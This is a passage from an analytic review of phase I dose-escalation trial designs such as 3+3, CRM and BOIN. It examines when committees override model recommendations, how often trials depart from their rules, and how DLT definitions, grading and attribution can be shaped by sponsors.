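Simulated trials also leave out disputes about whether a side effect counts and departures from the design, while reviews of completed trials include both. Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012), in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, reviewed 84 first-in-human trials of targeted cancer drugs, all of which had reached a maximum tolerated dose (MTD). They could compare how many patients received doses above or below the chosen MTD, but they could not tell whether each trial had chosen the correct one.

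| | 3+3 | Accelerated titration | Modified CRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 41 | 35 | 6 |
| Mean number of patients per trial | 44 | 41 | 38 |
| Mean number treated below the MTD | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| Mean number treated above the MTD | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| Range above the MTD | 0–40 | 1–28 | 0–7 |
| Mean ratio of MTD to starting dose | 9 | 22 | 30 |

The CRM trials treated fewer than half as many patients above the MTD, even though they escalated further from their starting dose. They did not treat fewer patients below it. With only six CRM trials, one or two unusual drugs could account for much of the difference, and Le Tourneau and colleagues call their conclusions "only hypothesis-generating". They also suspect that teams choose faster designs for drugs that looked safer in animals, in which case the drugs themselves would explain some of the difference.

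The 3+3 figures are odd because a team that follows the rule treats at most six patients at the dose where it stops, yet one trial treated 40 above the MTD. The published reports didn't explain why teams had treated more patients than the rule allowed. In a few cases, the team lowered the MTD retrospectively because of DLTs after the observation window, so patients treated at a dose that had seemed acceptable were then counted as overdosed. Departures from the rule may account for other cases. If so, the comparison reflects both the designs and how teams used them.

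In *Adaptive dose-finding studies*, Iasonos and O'Quigley (2014) reviewed 53 model-guided cancer trials, a larger sample but with no comparison group. On average, 18% of patients had a DLT, and the rate at doses above the MTD was 36%. The trials treated 39% of patients at the MTD and 74% at the MTD or one level away. Iasonos and O'Quigley conclude that the review confirms the safety of these designs, and the DLT rates do count against the fear that model-based designs give many patients intolerable doses. The 74% is weaker evidence of accuracy, because the MTD in each trial was the dose that trial had selected. A design that settled early on the wrong dose would also have treated most of its patients near that dose.

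The evidence, mostly from simulations, favours model-based designs over the 3+3 design on accuracy. It is plausible that they also expose fewer real patients to overdoses, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

### Judgment before the first dose

The trial team has to make several judgments before a model can recommend a dose. It must first choose a target DLT rate. Wheeler and colleagues report targets as high as 40% in some trials. In *Targeting synovial fibroblast proliferation in rheumatoid arthritis (TRAFIC)*, the team chose 35% because established arthritis drugs cause DLTs at a similar rate. But Frankel, Chung and colleagues argue in *Untenable dosing* that the choice of a particular target generally lacks a foundation.

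The choice of target can change the dose patients receive. With a 30% target, a BOIN team stays at the same dose after two DLTs in six patients. With a 25% target, the upper boundary falls to 0.298, so the same result requires a lower dose.

Clinicians must also guess the DLT rate at each dose. Collins (2019), a clinician who had planned a 3+3 trial in lymphoma, recalls agreeing to use the CRM partly because it would improve the chance of funding. When a colleague then asked for these rates, Collins replied, "What do you mean…… guess?" The 3+3 design also requires a view, usually an unstated one, of how toxic the doses are likely to be, because someone has to choose which ones to test.

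Good earlier data can make the initial guesses fairly reliable. For a French leukaemia trial of ssHHT, a semi-synthetic drug, investigators used Chinese experience with a non-synthetic form to guess DLT probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 33% and 50% for the five doses. After 18 patients, the estimates were 6%, 12%, 17%, 36% and 53%. The investigators may have guessed very well, but data from only 18 patients would also have had limited influence on the estimates.

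Safety limits involve judgment too. The team for Viola, another leukaemia trial, decided to stop if there was more than a 72% chance that the DLT risk at the lowest dose exceeded the target by at least 10%. The 72% figure came from asking clinicians which results at the lowest dose would make them want to stop, then adjusting the limit to match. *Local continual reassessment methods for dose finding and optimization in drug-combination trials* describes a removal rule like BOIN's and lets teams test cut-offs of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 in simulations. A cut-off of 0.90 would have removed the dose with two DLTs in three patients, because its probability of exceeding the target was 0.92.

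Wheeler and colleagues recommend that the statistician show the team what the model would do after many possible results, then revise the settings until the team is satisfied. Doctors therefore exercise their judgment on hypothetical cohorts before the trial, when no participant is ill, no cohort is waiting and nobody knows which decision would suit the sponsor.

Some limits, however, are added after the protocol is written. In *Phase 1 study of GSK3368715, a type I PRMT inhibitor*, the model recommended the dose most likely to have a DLT rate between 16% and 33%, and a protocol amendment later limited each increase to 50 mg.

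### When the committee disagrees with the model

After each cohort, the statistician updates the estimates and writes a short report with the recommended dose. The safety review committee may accept it or choose another dose because of side effects that were not DLTs. Wheeler and colleagues don't restrict the committee to lower doses, so under their procedure its judgment may override the rule in either direction.

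There are good reasons to let a committee reject the model's recommendation. *Practicalities in running early-phase trials*, which covers trials with long observation windows, advises that the model's dose "should never be followed blindly". Its example is severe difficulty swallowing during lung cancer treatment, which is so common that protocols usually don't count it as a DLT. If every participant at one dose has it, though, the dose may well be above the MTD, and the model would have no data showing this.

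In the ssHHT trial, described by Wheeler and colleagues, investigators rejected the model's recommendation. The first three patients received 0.5 mg per square metre of body surface a day and had no DLTs. The model then recommended 6 mg, the highest of the five doses, for much the same reason that the fictitious trial jumped to 60 mg. The investigators were uncomfortable with a twelvefold increase and gave 3 mg, which was still a sixfold increase and skipped one dose.

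One of the three patients at 3 mg had a DLT. The model next recommended 5 mg, where four of 12 patients had DLTs, and the team selected that dose as the MTD. The final estimate of the DLT risk at 6 mg was 53%. If that was about right, refusing 6 mg spared the second cohort a dose at which one or two of its three patients would probably have had a DLT. A ban on skipping doses would have been even more cautious, because that cohort would have received 1 mg.

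Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer (2008), in *Critical aspects of the Bayesian approach to phase I cancer trials*, used data from another trial in which a model made an even less acceptable recommendation. Brock (2023), in *Two-parameter logistic model for dose-finding by Neuenschwander, Branson & Gsponer*, lists 15 patients who took 1 to 10 mg without a DLT. The investigators then skipped two doses and gave 25 mg to two patients, both of whom had DLTs. When Brock refitted the CRM with the investigators' original guesses and a target DLT rate of 30%, it recommended raising the dose to 40 mg.

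| Dose | Original guess | Estimate from original guesses | Estimate from respaced guesses | Estimate from a two-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 mg | 2.5% | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| 20 mg | 4% | 15% | 28% | 27% |
| 25 mg | 5% | 17% | 38% | 33% |
| 30 mg | 10% | 25% | 47% | 38% |
| 40 mg | 17% | 34% | 56% | 47% |
| 50 mg | 30% | 48% | 64% | 54% |
| Closest to the target | | 40 mg | 20 mg | 25 mg |

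The cause was the original guesses, which ranged only from 1% to 5% across the first seven doses. In a power model, guesses that are close together keep the estimates close together. Raising the estimated DLT probability to 50% at 25 mg would also raise it to 34% at 1 mg and 43% at 10 mg. If those probabilities were correct, the chance that none of the 15 patients at the lower doses had a DLT would be about one in 1,700. The model therefore attributed the two DLTs at 25 mg mostly to chance.

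When Brock spaced the guesses more widely, the same model recommended going down to 20 mg. Brock calls the case a standard lesson in how not to choose the guesses. That is fair to the CRM, but good guesses are easier to choose after seeing the results. Neuenschwander and colleagues' two-parameter model was closest to the target at 25 mg, the dose that had just caused two DLTs in two patients. A limit on overdosing would have excluded that dose as well, because the model's median estimate of its DLT rate was 32%, so the chance that the true rate exceeded 33% was far above 25%.

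Neuenschwander and colleagues mention "difficulties encountered in the actual trial when applying the CRM". Brock does not record what the investigators did after the two DLTs, so the ssHHT trial is the clearer example of a refusal. The trial with the two DLTs is better evidence that a model can work exactly as specified and still recommend something few doctors would accept.

A committee can also change the data that the model uses. In the rViscumin trial, patient 11 had a DLT, severe weakness, at 4,000 nanograms per kilogram, and patient 26 later had one at 4,800. The safety review committee then reclassified patient 11's DLT as a lesser event because the weakness had resolved the same day. With the revised data, the model estimated a 21% DLT probability at 5,600, just above the 20% target, and the committee chose that dose for patient 27.

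The decision to escalate thus came immediately after a DLT, which some CRM trials forbid whatever the model recommends. Nobody had a DLT at 5,600, the eventual MTD, so the results don't suggest that the committee was wrong. But the model could not protect against a mistaken reclassification, because it uses whatever DLT count is entered, whether the change corrected an error or was merely convenient.

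### Whether outsiders can check a model

Yuan and colleagues note that many practitioners see the dose recommendations of complex models as coming from a "black box". This complaint doesn't apply to BOIN, because an ethics committee member with the table and the number of DLTs can check a BOIN decision as easily as a 3+3 decision, although there are more rows to read.

A CRM decision is harder to check, but an outsider can do it. Brock refitted a trial at least 15 years old using free software and a short list of results. An auditor needs every patient's dose and outcome, the guesses, the form of the model, the prior, the target and any safety limits. The audit fails even if only the guesses are missing, because the three versions in the table above recommend three different doses for the same patients.

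These details are not always in the protocol. *Practical recommendations for implementing a Bayesian adaptive phase I design* describes a trial of the COVID-19 drug molnupiravir that the team had to set up quickly. The protocol explained the general approach and when the team would update the model, and a separate document gave the final settings. An auditor would need both documents and proof that the second was complete before the results came in. The paper advises putting the evaluation in the protocol when there is time.

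Charts of dose transition pathways make dose decisions much easier to check, because the statistician runs the model in advance for every possible result. With cohorts of three, each cohort can have zero to three DLTs, so there are 16 possible sequences for two cohorts and 64 for three. Wheeler and colleagues recommend these charts mainly to help the team design the trial and advise the committee, but a reader with no statistical training could also use them to see whether the next dose matched the model. The review behind SPIRIT-DEFINE found that most protocols omit them.

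Overrides also make auditing harder. *Designing and evaluating dose-escalation studies made easy* lists several departures from the 3+3 design in a trial of quercetin, a plant compound, in 52 cancer patients. In one, two successive cohorts had DLTs at 1,400 mg per square metre, yet the next cohort received the same dose. A reader can spot this from the doses and DLTs alone. Once a team has departed from the 3+3 rule, however, the rule may not cover what to do next, while a CRM can use whatever data the team has collected.

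The sequence of doses in a CRM trial doesn't show whether the trial team followed the model or overruled it. To find out, an outsider has to rerun the model or read the statistician's report from before each meeting. Wheeler and colleagues provide for such a report, but an auditor can use it only if the sponsor keeps it and shares it.

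## What does investigator judgment add, and how often does practice depart from the rule?

Whether a trial uses a counting rule or a model, the calculation usually includes only whether each patient had a DLT during the observation window. The doctors treating these patients know far more about them. The case for investigator judgment is that some of this knowledge should change the next dose, and nobody can write all of it into a protocol beforehand.

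### Harm that never becomes a DLT

Counting DLTs misses moderate harm. Suppose all three patients at a dose have weeks of nausea and fatigue, but none meets the definition of a DLT. The count is zero, just as it would be if all three had felt well, so a 3+3 team escalates. Frankel, Garrett-Mayer and Krailo (2022), in *Explicit underdose control based on toxicity*, argue that in some settings such a dose may already be too high. They also mention near-DLTs, which the count ignores, and particularly devastating DLTs, which count the same as those that barely meet the definition.

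Protocols leave out other harms because doctors expect them, such as the severe difficulty swallowing (dysphagia) that is common during lung cancer treatment. *Practicalities in running early-phase trials* advises teams to set a maximum acceptable rate for such side effects in advance where possible, but its authors doubt that anyone can foresee every case.

Three cases of dysphagia in three patients should worry a committee more if dysphagia is uncommon without the new drug. If the standard treatment causes it in 20% of patients, the chance that all three would have it anyway is less than 1%. If the rate is 60%, the chance is 22%, and three cases are much weaker evidence that the new drug is to blame. A doctor may be the first to notice the pattern, but the committee needs the background rate to interpret it.

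Late harm is harder to handle because the team may have to choose the next dose before the harm appears. Radiotherapy can cause side effects six months or more after treatment. Harm can also build up over repeated courses of a drug. If each four-week course carries a 10% risk of a severe side effect, the risk of at least one over six courses is 47%. A 3+3 team that counts only the first course has a 91% chance of escalating past that dose.

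The time-to-event CRM deals with part of this problem by rule. It uses data from participants still in the observation window, but gives them less weight. In CHARIOT, a British trial in oesophageal cancer, the window is 24 weeks. With the most common weighting, someone who has gone six weeks without a DLT would count as a quarter of a patient, while anyone who has had a DLT counts in full. A trial of olaparib in lung cancer used a one-year window and gave half the weight to the first three months, because the team expected about as many early DLTs as late ones.

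Investigators use judgment in cases these rules don't cover. The olaparib team had a formula for patients who received less than 80% of the planned dose. The CHARIOT team has no such formula and doesn't define who is evaluable, so its management group considers how much treatment each person received when it chooses the next dose. According to the same paper, investigators also more often decline the model's recommendation to escalate in time-to-event trials than in ordinary CRM trials, because late side effects take time to appear.

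Investigators can also use judgment to respond to safety news from outside the trial. If a similar drug causes liver failure in another company's trial, the DLT count and the model's recommendation don't change, so someone has to decide whether the news matters. Judgment is also needed for people already taking a dose that now looks too toxic. Their doctors may want to lower it immediately, but an escalation rule only covers the next cohort.

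### Judgment inside limits

Investigators can use judgment in a trial that has rules. Frankel and colleagues favour the way teams usually apply the Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM), the two-parameter design that Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed. The model rules out doses that are too likely to be toxic and suggests one of the rest, and the doctors then use everything they know to choose among the remaining doses. Frankel and colleagues call this "proscriptive, not prescriptive". They add that ethics committees require statistical limits so that no investigator's judgment can expose patients to unbounded risk.

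At the upper limit, investigators may override the rule only to withhold a dose that it would allow.

Frankel and colleagues, responding to a proposal for a second limit to prevent doses that are too low, ask what such a limit would add. The model's settings partly reflect the investigator's answers to abstract questions before the trial. If the same investigator later sees real patients and prefers not to escalate, it seems odd to let those answers override that preference. Where the usual target range for the DLT rate might be 16% to 33%, they would accept any dose with a rate between 0% and 33%. They would then choose among the tolerable doses using other evidence, such as whether the drug is having its intended biological effect. They make an exception for a few situations, mainly short treatments meant to cure, in which too low a dose could deprive a patient of the chance of a cure.

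The proposal's supporters reasonably objected that the overdose limit can be too strict. In their hypothetical trial, three patients take each of four doses, from 10 mg to 100 mg, and none of the 12 has a dose-limiting toxicity, but the limit still forbids 200 mg. Frankel and colleagues reply that this may be because 200 mg doubles the dose, which few 3+3 trials would do so late, and that the limit might have allowed a 40% increase. If so, the team could add an intermediate dose instead of overriding the limit.

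Most of the examples in favour of discretion support staying at a dose or reducing it. They include moderate side effects in every patient, expected side effects that become too common, late harm and worrying findings from elsewhere. The strongest reasons to escalate beyond what a rule allows are that its limit was badly set or that a DLT clearly had another cause. Frankel and colleagues claim that flexibility can make the results of phase I trials more reproducible, because the same patients never arrive in the same order twice, but they present this as an opinion and offer no data.

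### Experts against formulas

Psychologists have long studied a related question, whether an expert who weighs information informally predicts what will happen to a person better than a formula does. When Paul Meehl published a book comparing the two methods in 1954, about 20 studies existed, and in practically all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert. When Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the question in *Science* in 1989, there were nearly 100 studies, with much the same result.

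The most cited figures come from a later analysis of 136 studies. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula was almost always equal or superior to expert judgment. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a later preface in which Meehl says that no more than 5% of studies favoured the clinician.

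People seem to be good at collecting information but worse at combining it. A doctor may notice that a patient looks unwell before any test shows it, then give that observation too much weight one day and too little another, whereas a formula gives it the same weight every time.

Results from individual medical studies are more mixed. *Comparison of Statistical and Clinical Predictions of Functional Outcome after Ischemic Stroke* (Thompson, Murray and colleagues, 2014) followed 931 stroke patients in Edinburgh. Of the patients who were alive and independent six months later, doctors had correctly predicted that outcome for 96%, and five statistical models for 94% to 96%. Doctors and models were about equally accurate for these patients, but the figures don't cover those who died or were dependent.

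*Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* also found that clinicians and a model were about equally accurate, this time at predicting whether patients treated for self-injury would stop harming themselves. The clinicians were right 63% of the time and the model 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Adding the clinicians' predictions to the model didn't improve it. The clinicians were no more accurate when they were more confident, and the study found no sign that they improved as they treated more patients.

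*Creation of clinical algorithms for decision-making in oncology* cites repeated findings that cancer doctors' intuitive estimates of how long palliative patients will live are mostly inaccurate and tend to be too optimistic. Many people in phase I cancer trials have advanced disease, so these are often the same doctors and similar patients. A committee that is too optimistic about its patients' survival could also be too optimistic about what dose they can tolerate, although predicting survival and choosing a dose are different tasks.

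Meehl allowed for one kind of exception to following a formula. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a man will go to the cinema on Friday, and you then learn that he has broken his leg. Ignoring the formula is justified because the injury is rare, easy to verify and almost certain to change the outcome. Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned that people who are free to override a formula identify too many such exceptions.

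In a dose escalation trial, a death from a closely related drug may be a good reason to depart from the prespecified rule, and so may the discovery that the pharmacy gave a cohort the wrong dose. Both are unusual, and an outsider could confirm them. A patient's existing frailty is a much weaker reason to disregard a dose-limiting toxicity. Nearly every trial of advanced cancer includes a very frail patient, and it is hard to show that a stronger patient would have avoided the toxicity.

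### Three patients and no feedback

These studies don't apply directly to dose escalation, which is even further from the usual comparison than ordinary medical decisions are. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* finds the general results hard to apply even to those ordinary decisions, partly because many of the reviews combine medicine with fields such as finance and education.

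The main difference is in how the formula is derived. In a typical study of this kind, researchers use many past cases with known outcomes to work out how much weight each piece of information deserves. Nobody has such cases for a new drug. The numbers in the 3+3 design don't come from data on earlier patients, and a CRM starts from clinicians' guesses. The average advantage of 10% is therefore very weak evidence of how either design would perform against an experienced committee.

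A safety review committee gets almost no useful feedback on its judgments. Experts can develop good intuition when they make similar predictions many times and soon learn whether they were right. The committee learns how many patients had DLTs, but never the true DLT probability, and it doesn't see what would have happened at a dose it refused. After the ssHHT investigators rejected a twelvefold increase, for example, nobody in the trial took that dose. The next trial may involve a different drug, different patients and different side effects. If the clinicians in the self-injury study did not visibly improve with practice, there is little reason to expect committee members to improve, since they have less feedback to learn from.

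Researchers could directly test clinicians' judgment against dosing rules by showing them simulated trials in which the true DLT probabilities are known, letting them choose each dose, and comparing their choices with those of the 3+3 design, the CRM and BOIN. None of the studies above did this. Until someone does, the research on experts and formulas is a good reason to let doctors report what they notice and to weigh it by a consistent method. It is also a reason to be suspicious of frequent overrides, but it doesn't show that a rule based on three patients beats a careful committee with the same data.

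### The quercetin trial, step by step

The quercetin trial, published in 1996, shows how far a team can depart from its rule. The investigators planned nine doses, from 60 to 1,700 mg per square metre of body surface, and up to 18 cohorts of three. They were willing to accept a 20% risk of moderate kidney damage. *Designing and evaluating dose-escalation studies made easy* lists the trial's departures from the 3+3 design, given below in sequence.

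| Cohort | What the team did | What the common 3+3 design would require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | Raised the dose to 1,400 mg after a DLT at 945 mg in cohort 7 | Three more patients at 945 mg |
| 12 | Stayed at 1,400 mg after DLTs in both cohorts 10 and 11, and treated four patients | A lower dose |
| 13 | Reduced the dose to 945 mg after no DLTs in cohort 12 | A lower dose, already due one cohort earlier |
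| 16 and 17 | Treated two patients in each cohort | Three patients in each cohort |
| 18 | Raised the dose from 630 mg to 945 mg after a DLT in cohort 17, and treated two patients | More patients at 630 mg |

Three of these decisions gave patients a higher dose than the rule allowed. The increase for cohort 8 is the hardest to defend, because only three people had taken 945 mg and one of them had just had a DLT. The increase for cohort 18 looks more reasonable, because it returned to 945 mg after at least six earlier patients had taken that dose.

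The dose reduction for cohort 13 is on the list because the four patients in cohort 12 had no DLTs, so lowering the dose was more cautious than the rule if judged by that cohort alone. But patients in two earlier cohorts had already had DLTs at 1,400 mg, so the rule had arguably required this reduction before cohort 12. Once a team has departed from a 3+3 design, it can be unclear whether its next decision is another departure or a correction.

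The paper re-analysed the trial with its authors' own model-based software. After cohort 7, the software recommended staying at 945 mg. This supports the model less than it seems to, because the authors had set the software never to escalate straight after a DLT, so it could not have recommended 1,400 mg whatever the estimates were. After all 52 patients, the model put the MTD at 998 mg, or 1,090 mg without the authors' pessimistic starting assumptions. The highest planned dose below both estimates was 945 mg, which the original investigators also chose.

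The departures therefore don't seem to have changed the final answer, but they did change which doses patients received. Some received 1,700 mg, which the authors call "clearly too high" and which they think their design would probably never have given. The paper doesn't report why the investigators made any of these decisions, some of which may have had good medical reasons.

### How often cohorts differ from the plan

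The quercetin trial is one case, and its critics were promoting an alternative. *Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examined one kind of departure, from the planned cohort size, in 102 dose escalation trials published in three cancer journals between January 2017 and May 2018. Only 45 of the reports gave the size of each cohort, and 10 of those 45 trials kept to the planned size throughout. Across the 45 trials, 85 of 331 cohorts (26%) differed from the plan, ranging from three patients too few to four too many.

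None of the 45 reports explained how or why the deviations occurred, or how the team dealt with them. Park and colleagues suggest some likely reasons from their own experience on ethics and safety committees. A team may decide, out of caution, to add patients because it is worried about persistent mild side effects or can't tell whether the drug caused a severe one.

When a cohort is too small, it is usually because a patient dropped out or could not be evaluated. Suppose three patients enter a trial with a 28-day observation window on days 1, 7 and 15, and on day 38 the team finds that the third can't be evaluated. A replacement would need another 28 days of observation, so investigators often prefer to make the dose decision with the two patients they have.

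A deviation of this kind usually means that the rule no longer covered the situation, not that the team chose a forbidden dose. Of the 45 trials, 42 used the 3+3 design or a variant, which generally has no instruction for two, four or five patients unless at least two of them have had DLTs. The team must then improvise, and Park and colleagues note that protocols and publications typically don't describe how. If a team escalates because neither of two evaluable patients had a DLT, it is applying a much weaker test than if it had three. At a dose with a 40% DLT probability, two patients will both avoid a DLT 36% of the time, compared with 22% for three.

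Park and colleagues then simulated trials to find out how much such deviations matter. They used nine patterns of true toxicity across five doses and simulated 5,000 trials for each pattern, with cohorts of three and at most 30 patients. In one set of simulations, cohort sizes varied at random, as often as they had in the real trials. In others, the team responded to a DLT by enlarging the next cohort to four, reducing it to two, or enlarging the current cohort to four.

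Deviations had very little effect on model-based designs and BOIN. With a 30% target, random deviations lowered the chance of finding the correct MTD by an average of 0.9 percentage points under the CRM and 0.8 under BOIN. The results were similar when half of all cohorts deviated. When DLTs triggered the deviations, accuracy changed by less than 0.5 percentage points on average, although the share of patients treated above the MTD shifted somewhat more in some scenarios.

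This is good evidence that a CRM or BOIN team can lose or add a patient without harming the design much. It is not direct evidence about the 42 trials that used some form of 3+3. Park and colleagues simulated the 3+3 only with perfect compliance, because it has no rule for imperfect compliance. Even then, it found the correct MTD in only 35% of trials, about 25 percentage points less often than the CRM or BOIN. But it treated a smaller share of patients above the MTD, 15 points lower than the CRM and 11 points lower than BOIN.

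The simulations also assume that a team changes its cohorts by a fixed pattern, so they don't cover a team that watches each result arrive and closes the cohort as soon as the count allows a higher dose. Two of the researchers, Liu and Yuan, developed BOIN, so they had an interest in showing that it performs well when practice departs from the plan. The finding is still plausible, because both designs can use any number of patients.

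### What readers can check

Readers usually couldn't have detected a deviation in the 57 reports that Park and colleagues had to exclude. Those reports gave the total number of patients at each dose but not the order in which cohorts received it, which readers need to check a sequential rule. In the quercetin trial, for example, a total for 1,400 mg would not have shown that the team stayed at that dose after two cohorts with DLTs.

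Nobody can calculate from published reports how often teams break escalation rules. Among trials whose reports gave enough detail to check, 22% kept to their planned cohort sizes, but those reports may not be typical, and the figure covers only cohort size. Even a serious breach can stay hidden, as it did in the Pennsylvania gene therapy trial until after a participant died.

Protocols are more informative but far from complete. Villacampa and colleagues checked 106 of them against a list of up to 68 items and found that the protocols adequately reported 65.1% of applicable items. Only two protocols passed 80%. These figures probably overstate the quality of reporting, since the reviewers counted partly reported items as adequate. Every protocol gave the planned cohort size, so it is strange for a published report to omit the actual size.

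Industry-funded protocols scored about six percentage points higher than others after the reviewers allowed for trial size. Villacampa and colleagues suggest this is because regulators are more likely to review them. On this evidence, commercial sponsors don't write less complete protocols than universities and hospitals do, though they may have stronger reasons to continue a trial.

The main attempt to improve published reports is CONSORT-DEFINE, which Yap, Solovyeva and colleagues (2023) describe in *Enhancing reporting quality and impact of early phase dose-finding clinical trials*. It adds 21 new items to CONSORT, the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials, and modifies 19 others. The developers surveyed 206 people from 24 countries about which items to include, then settled most of the disputed ones at a meeting of 32 delegates and two patient representatives. Several items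 directly concern whether a team followed its rule.

| What authors should report | What a reader could then check |
| --- | --- |
| The planned cohort size, and how many participants were at each dose at each interim analysis | Whether the cohorts matched the plan |
| The decision rules set in advance, and the planned and actual timing of each data review | What the rule required, and whether the review took place on time |
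| Each decision to adapt the trial, when the team made it and on what basis, with the interim results it used | Whether the team followed the rule or departed from it |
| Important changes outside the planned design, such as extra doses, with reasons | Whether the team changed the rule during the trial |
| Who sat on the safety review committee, their competing interests, and whether the committee was independent of the sponsor | Who was in a position to favour continuing |
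| Who saw the interim results and who decided to end the trial or the escalation | Who was responsible for the final decision |

Authors who can't fit all of this into the main paper may put it in an accessible protocol or a supplement, and they should explain anything they leave out. The checklist is guidance, so its effect depends on whether authors use it and journals require it. Yap and colleagues cite a review that found poor reporting even though the general CONSORT checklist was already available. Of 476 reports from 2011 to 2020, fewer than a quarter explained the choice of starting dose and fewer than 40% gave the planned or maximum number of participants. Reporting generally did not improve over the decade.

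Reporting the new items takes little extra work, because the committee should already have the information in its minutes. The quercetin trial, for example, had 18 cohorts and therefore 17 decisions between cohorts. A table with one row per decision could give the dose, the number of DLTs, the rule's recommendation and the reason for any departure.

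## Where can a sponsor influence the decision without breaking the rule?

Every escalation rule depends on how many participants had a DLT and how many count towards the total. Both counts result from decisions that begin when the sponsor drafts the protocol and may continue after dosing has halted. A sponsor that wants to continue can try to influence any of them while following the rule exactly. Most of these decisions require medical judgment, so the influence can be hard to detect.

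| Decision | Who usually makes it | What record remains | Main safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Define a DLT | Sponsor and lead investigator | Protocol | The regulator and ethics committee review it before the first dose |
| Grade a side effect | Investigator at the site | Medical notes and trial database | Published grading criteria, and checks of the database against the notes |
| Decide what caused it | Investigator, sometimes followed by the sponsor or committee | An entry for each event | In the EU, a sponsor cannot downgrade the investigator's view in safety reports |
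| Declare a participant not evaluable | Investigator or committee, using the protocol's definition | Often only a total in the published report | A definition that keeps in anyone who left because of side effects |
| Set the observation window | Sponsor | Protocol | Outside review before the first dose |
| Amend the protocol | Sponsor | Dated amendment | Outside approval if the change is substantial |
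| Restart after a halt | Sponsor, usually with the committee | Committee minutes or an amendment | Outside approval, unless the protocol already sets the conditions |

Outside reviewers examine the definition of a dose-limiting toxicity and the observation window before anyone takes the drug. But they rarely check an adverse event's grade, its attributed cause, or a patient's exclusion from the toxicity count before the next cohort receives its dose.

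### What counts as a DLT

Frankel and colleagues describe a typical definition of dose-limiting toxicity, which covers severe side effects that doctors can't readily reverse, life-threatening ones, and any that keep a patient from continuing treatment. Protocols specify the details very differently. Le Tourneau, Razak and colleagues (2011), in *Heterogeneity in the definition of dose-limiting toxicity*, reviewed 155 phase I trials of targeted cancer drugs and found that the same side effect had to be much more severe in some trials than in others before it counted.

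*Definition of dose-limiting toxicity in phase I cancer clinical trials* (2011), a conference abstract on the same review, reports that the definitions named 46 categories of organ-specific side effects. For side effects outside the blood, 13% of trials required a minimum duration and 12% considered whether the harm was reversible. Such conditions are reasonable, since a day of vomiting shouldn't end a cancer trial, but each one removes some events from the count.

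An exemption can exclude too many side effects from the count of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs). *Quick efficacy seeking trial (QuEST1)* describes a prostate cancer trial of a drug combination in which a severe side effect did not count as a DLT if doctors already associated it with any of the four drugs. The safety evaluation was meant to detect toxicity that was "increased or unexpected" in the combination. The exemption makes sense for finding unexpected side effects, but it makes increased ones harder to detect. If every patient who took the combination had a known severe side effect of one drug, the DLT count could still be zero.

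Definitions can also leave gaps. In *A phase I study of bendamustine hydrochloride*, a dose became the MTD if two patients had an "identical" DLT, and the team could escalate if no more than one patient in six had a DLT. If one patient had severe nerve damage and another a dangerous infection, neither condition applied, so somebody had to decide. The European criteria for healthy volunteers avoid this problem by counting severe reactions in different organs together.

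Teams don't always keep to their original definition of a DLT. In the 155 trials that Le Tourneau and colleagues reviewed, 18% of teams eventually counted side effects that the original definition didn't include, and 8% left out some that it did. Departures towards caution were about twice as common, which counts against the idea that teams routinely bend definitions to keep escalating. But these figures come from published reports, and a team has less reason to publicise a DLT it left out than one it added.

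### How severe it was

Grading is less objective than it looks. Most cancer trials use criteria published by the US National Cancer Institute, which grade diarrhoea partly by how many more stools a patient has each day than before the trial. An increase of four to six is grade 2, and seven or more is grade 3. A patient who now has nine stools a day has grade 3 diarrhoea if the usual number was two, but grade 2 if it was four. The baseline count recorded before the first dose can therefore determine whether this patient has a possible DLT.

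*Improving attribution of adverse events in oncology clinical trials* (2019) recommends recording patients' condition at entry more completely. That would help with grading events and deciding what caused them. Protocols can also give little guidance on grading. *Identification, collection, and reporting of harms among non-industry-sponsored randomized clinical trials* examined 30 protocols for trials in critically ill patients, and only six gave any guidance on severity grades. These were not dose escalation trials, but they show that academic protocols can leave much of the grading to the doctor's judgment too.

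Entering a grade that the medical notes contradict breaks the rule outright. The US government alleged that this happened in the Pennsylvania gene therapy trial. A sponsor can influence grades more subtly through data queries, in which its staff ask an investigator to check an entry. If they query grade 3 events more often than grade 2, investigators will lower more grades than they raise, even if they all answer honestly. Trial databases normally log each change, so an auditor could count the changes in each direction. Such an audit works best for blood tests, because anyone can regrade a laboratory value, whereas the only evidence of a patient's fatigue may be the doctor's note.

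### Whether the drug caused it

Most protocols count a severe event as a DLT only if the drug at least possibly caused it. According to *Statistical controversies in clinical research* (2017), the treating physician makes this judgment, called attribution, based on the patient's condition at entry, medical history and other illnesses, and the drug's known safety profile. The usual scale has five categories, from unrelated to definitely related.

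Cancer can cause many of the same problems as cancer drugs. Cancer World (2017) names fatigue and abnormal liver tests as particular difficulties in patients with advanced disease. Other medicines are also possible causes. At Richmond Pharmacology, whose stopping template appears above, the protocol for one drug interaction study allowed the team to drop a companion drug that had caused a serious reaction and continue the rest of the trial. This is sensible if the team has correctly identified which drug caused the reaction.

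Placebo groups offer a way to test these judgments, because the study drug can't have caused their adverse events. In two randomised cancer trials with a total of 398 patients on placebo, doctors attributed 47% of these patients' adverse events to the study drug in one trial and 50% in the other. When a patient had the same event at several visits, the doctors changed their attribution at least once in about a third of cases. This measures doctors' consistency over time, not whether two doctors would agree about the same patient. Even so, the inconsistency is a concern because one event can decide the next dose.

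The pattern also appears outside cancer. *Rapid overview of systematic reviews of nocebo effects* found that almost half of patients on placebo, across several conditions, had adverse events attributed to the drug. After a comparison with untreated groups, the overview concludes that neither the natural course of illness nor misattribution is likely to explain these events. Some patients may develop real symptoms because they expect side effects, and a doctor would find it very hard to tell these from drug effects.

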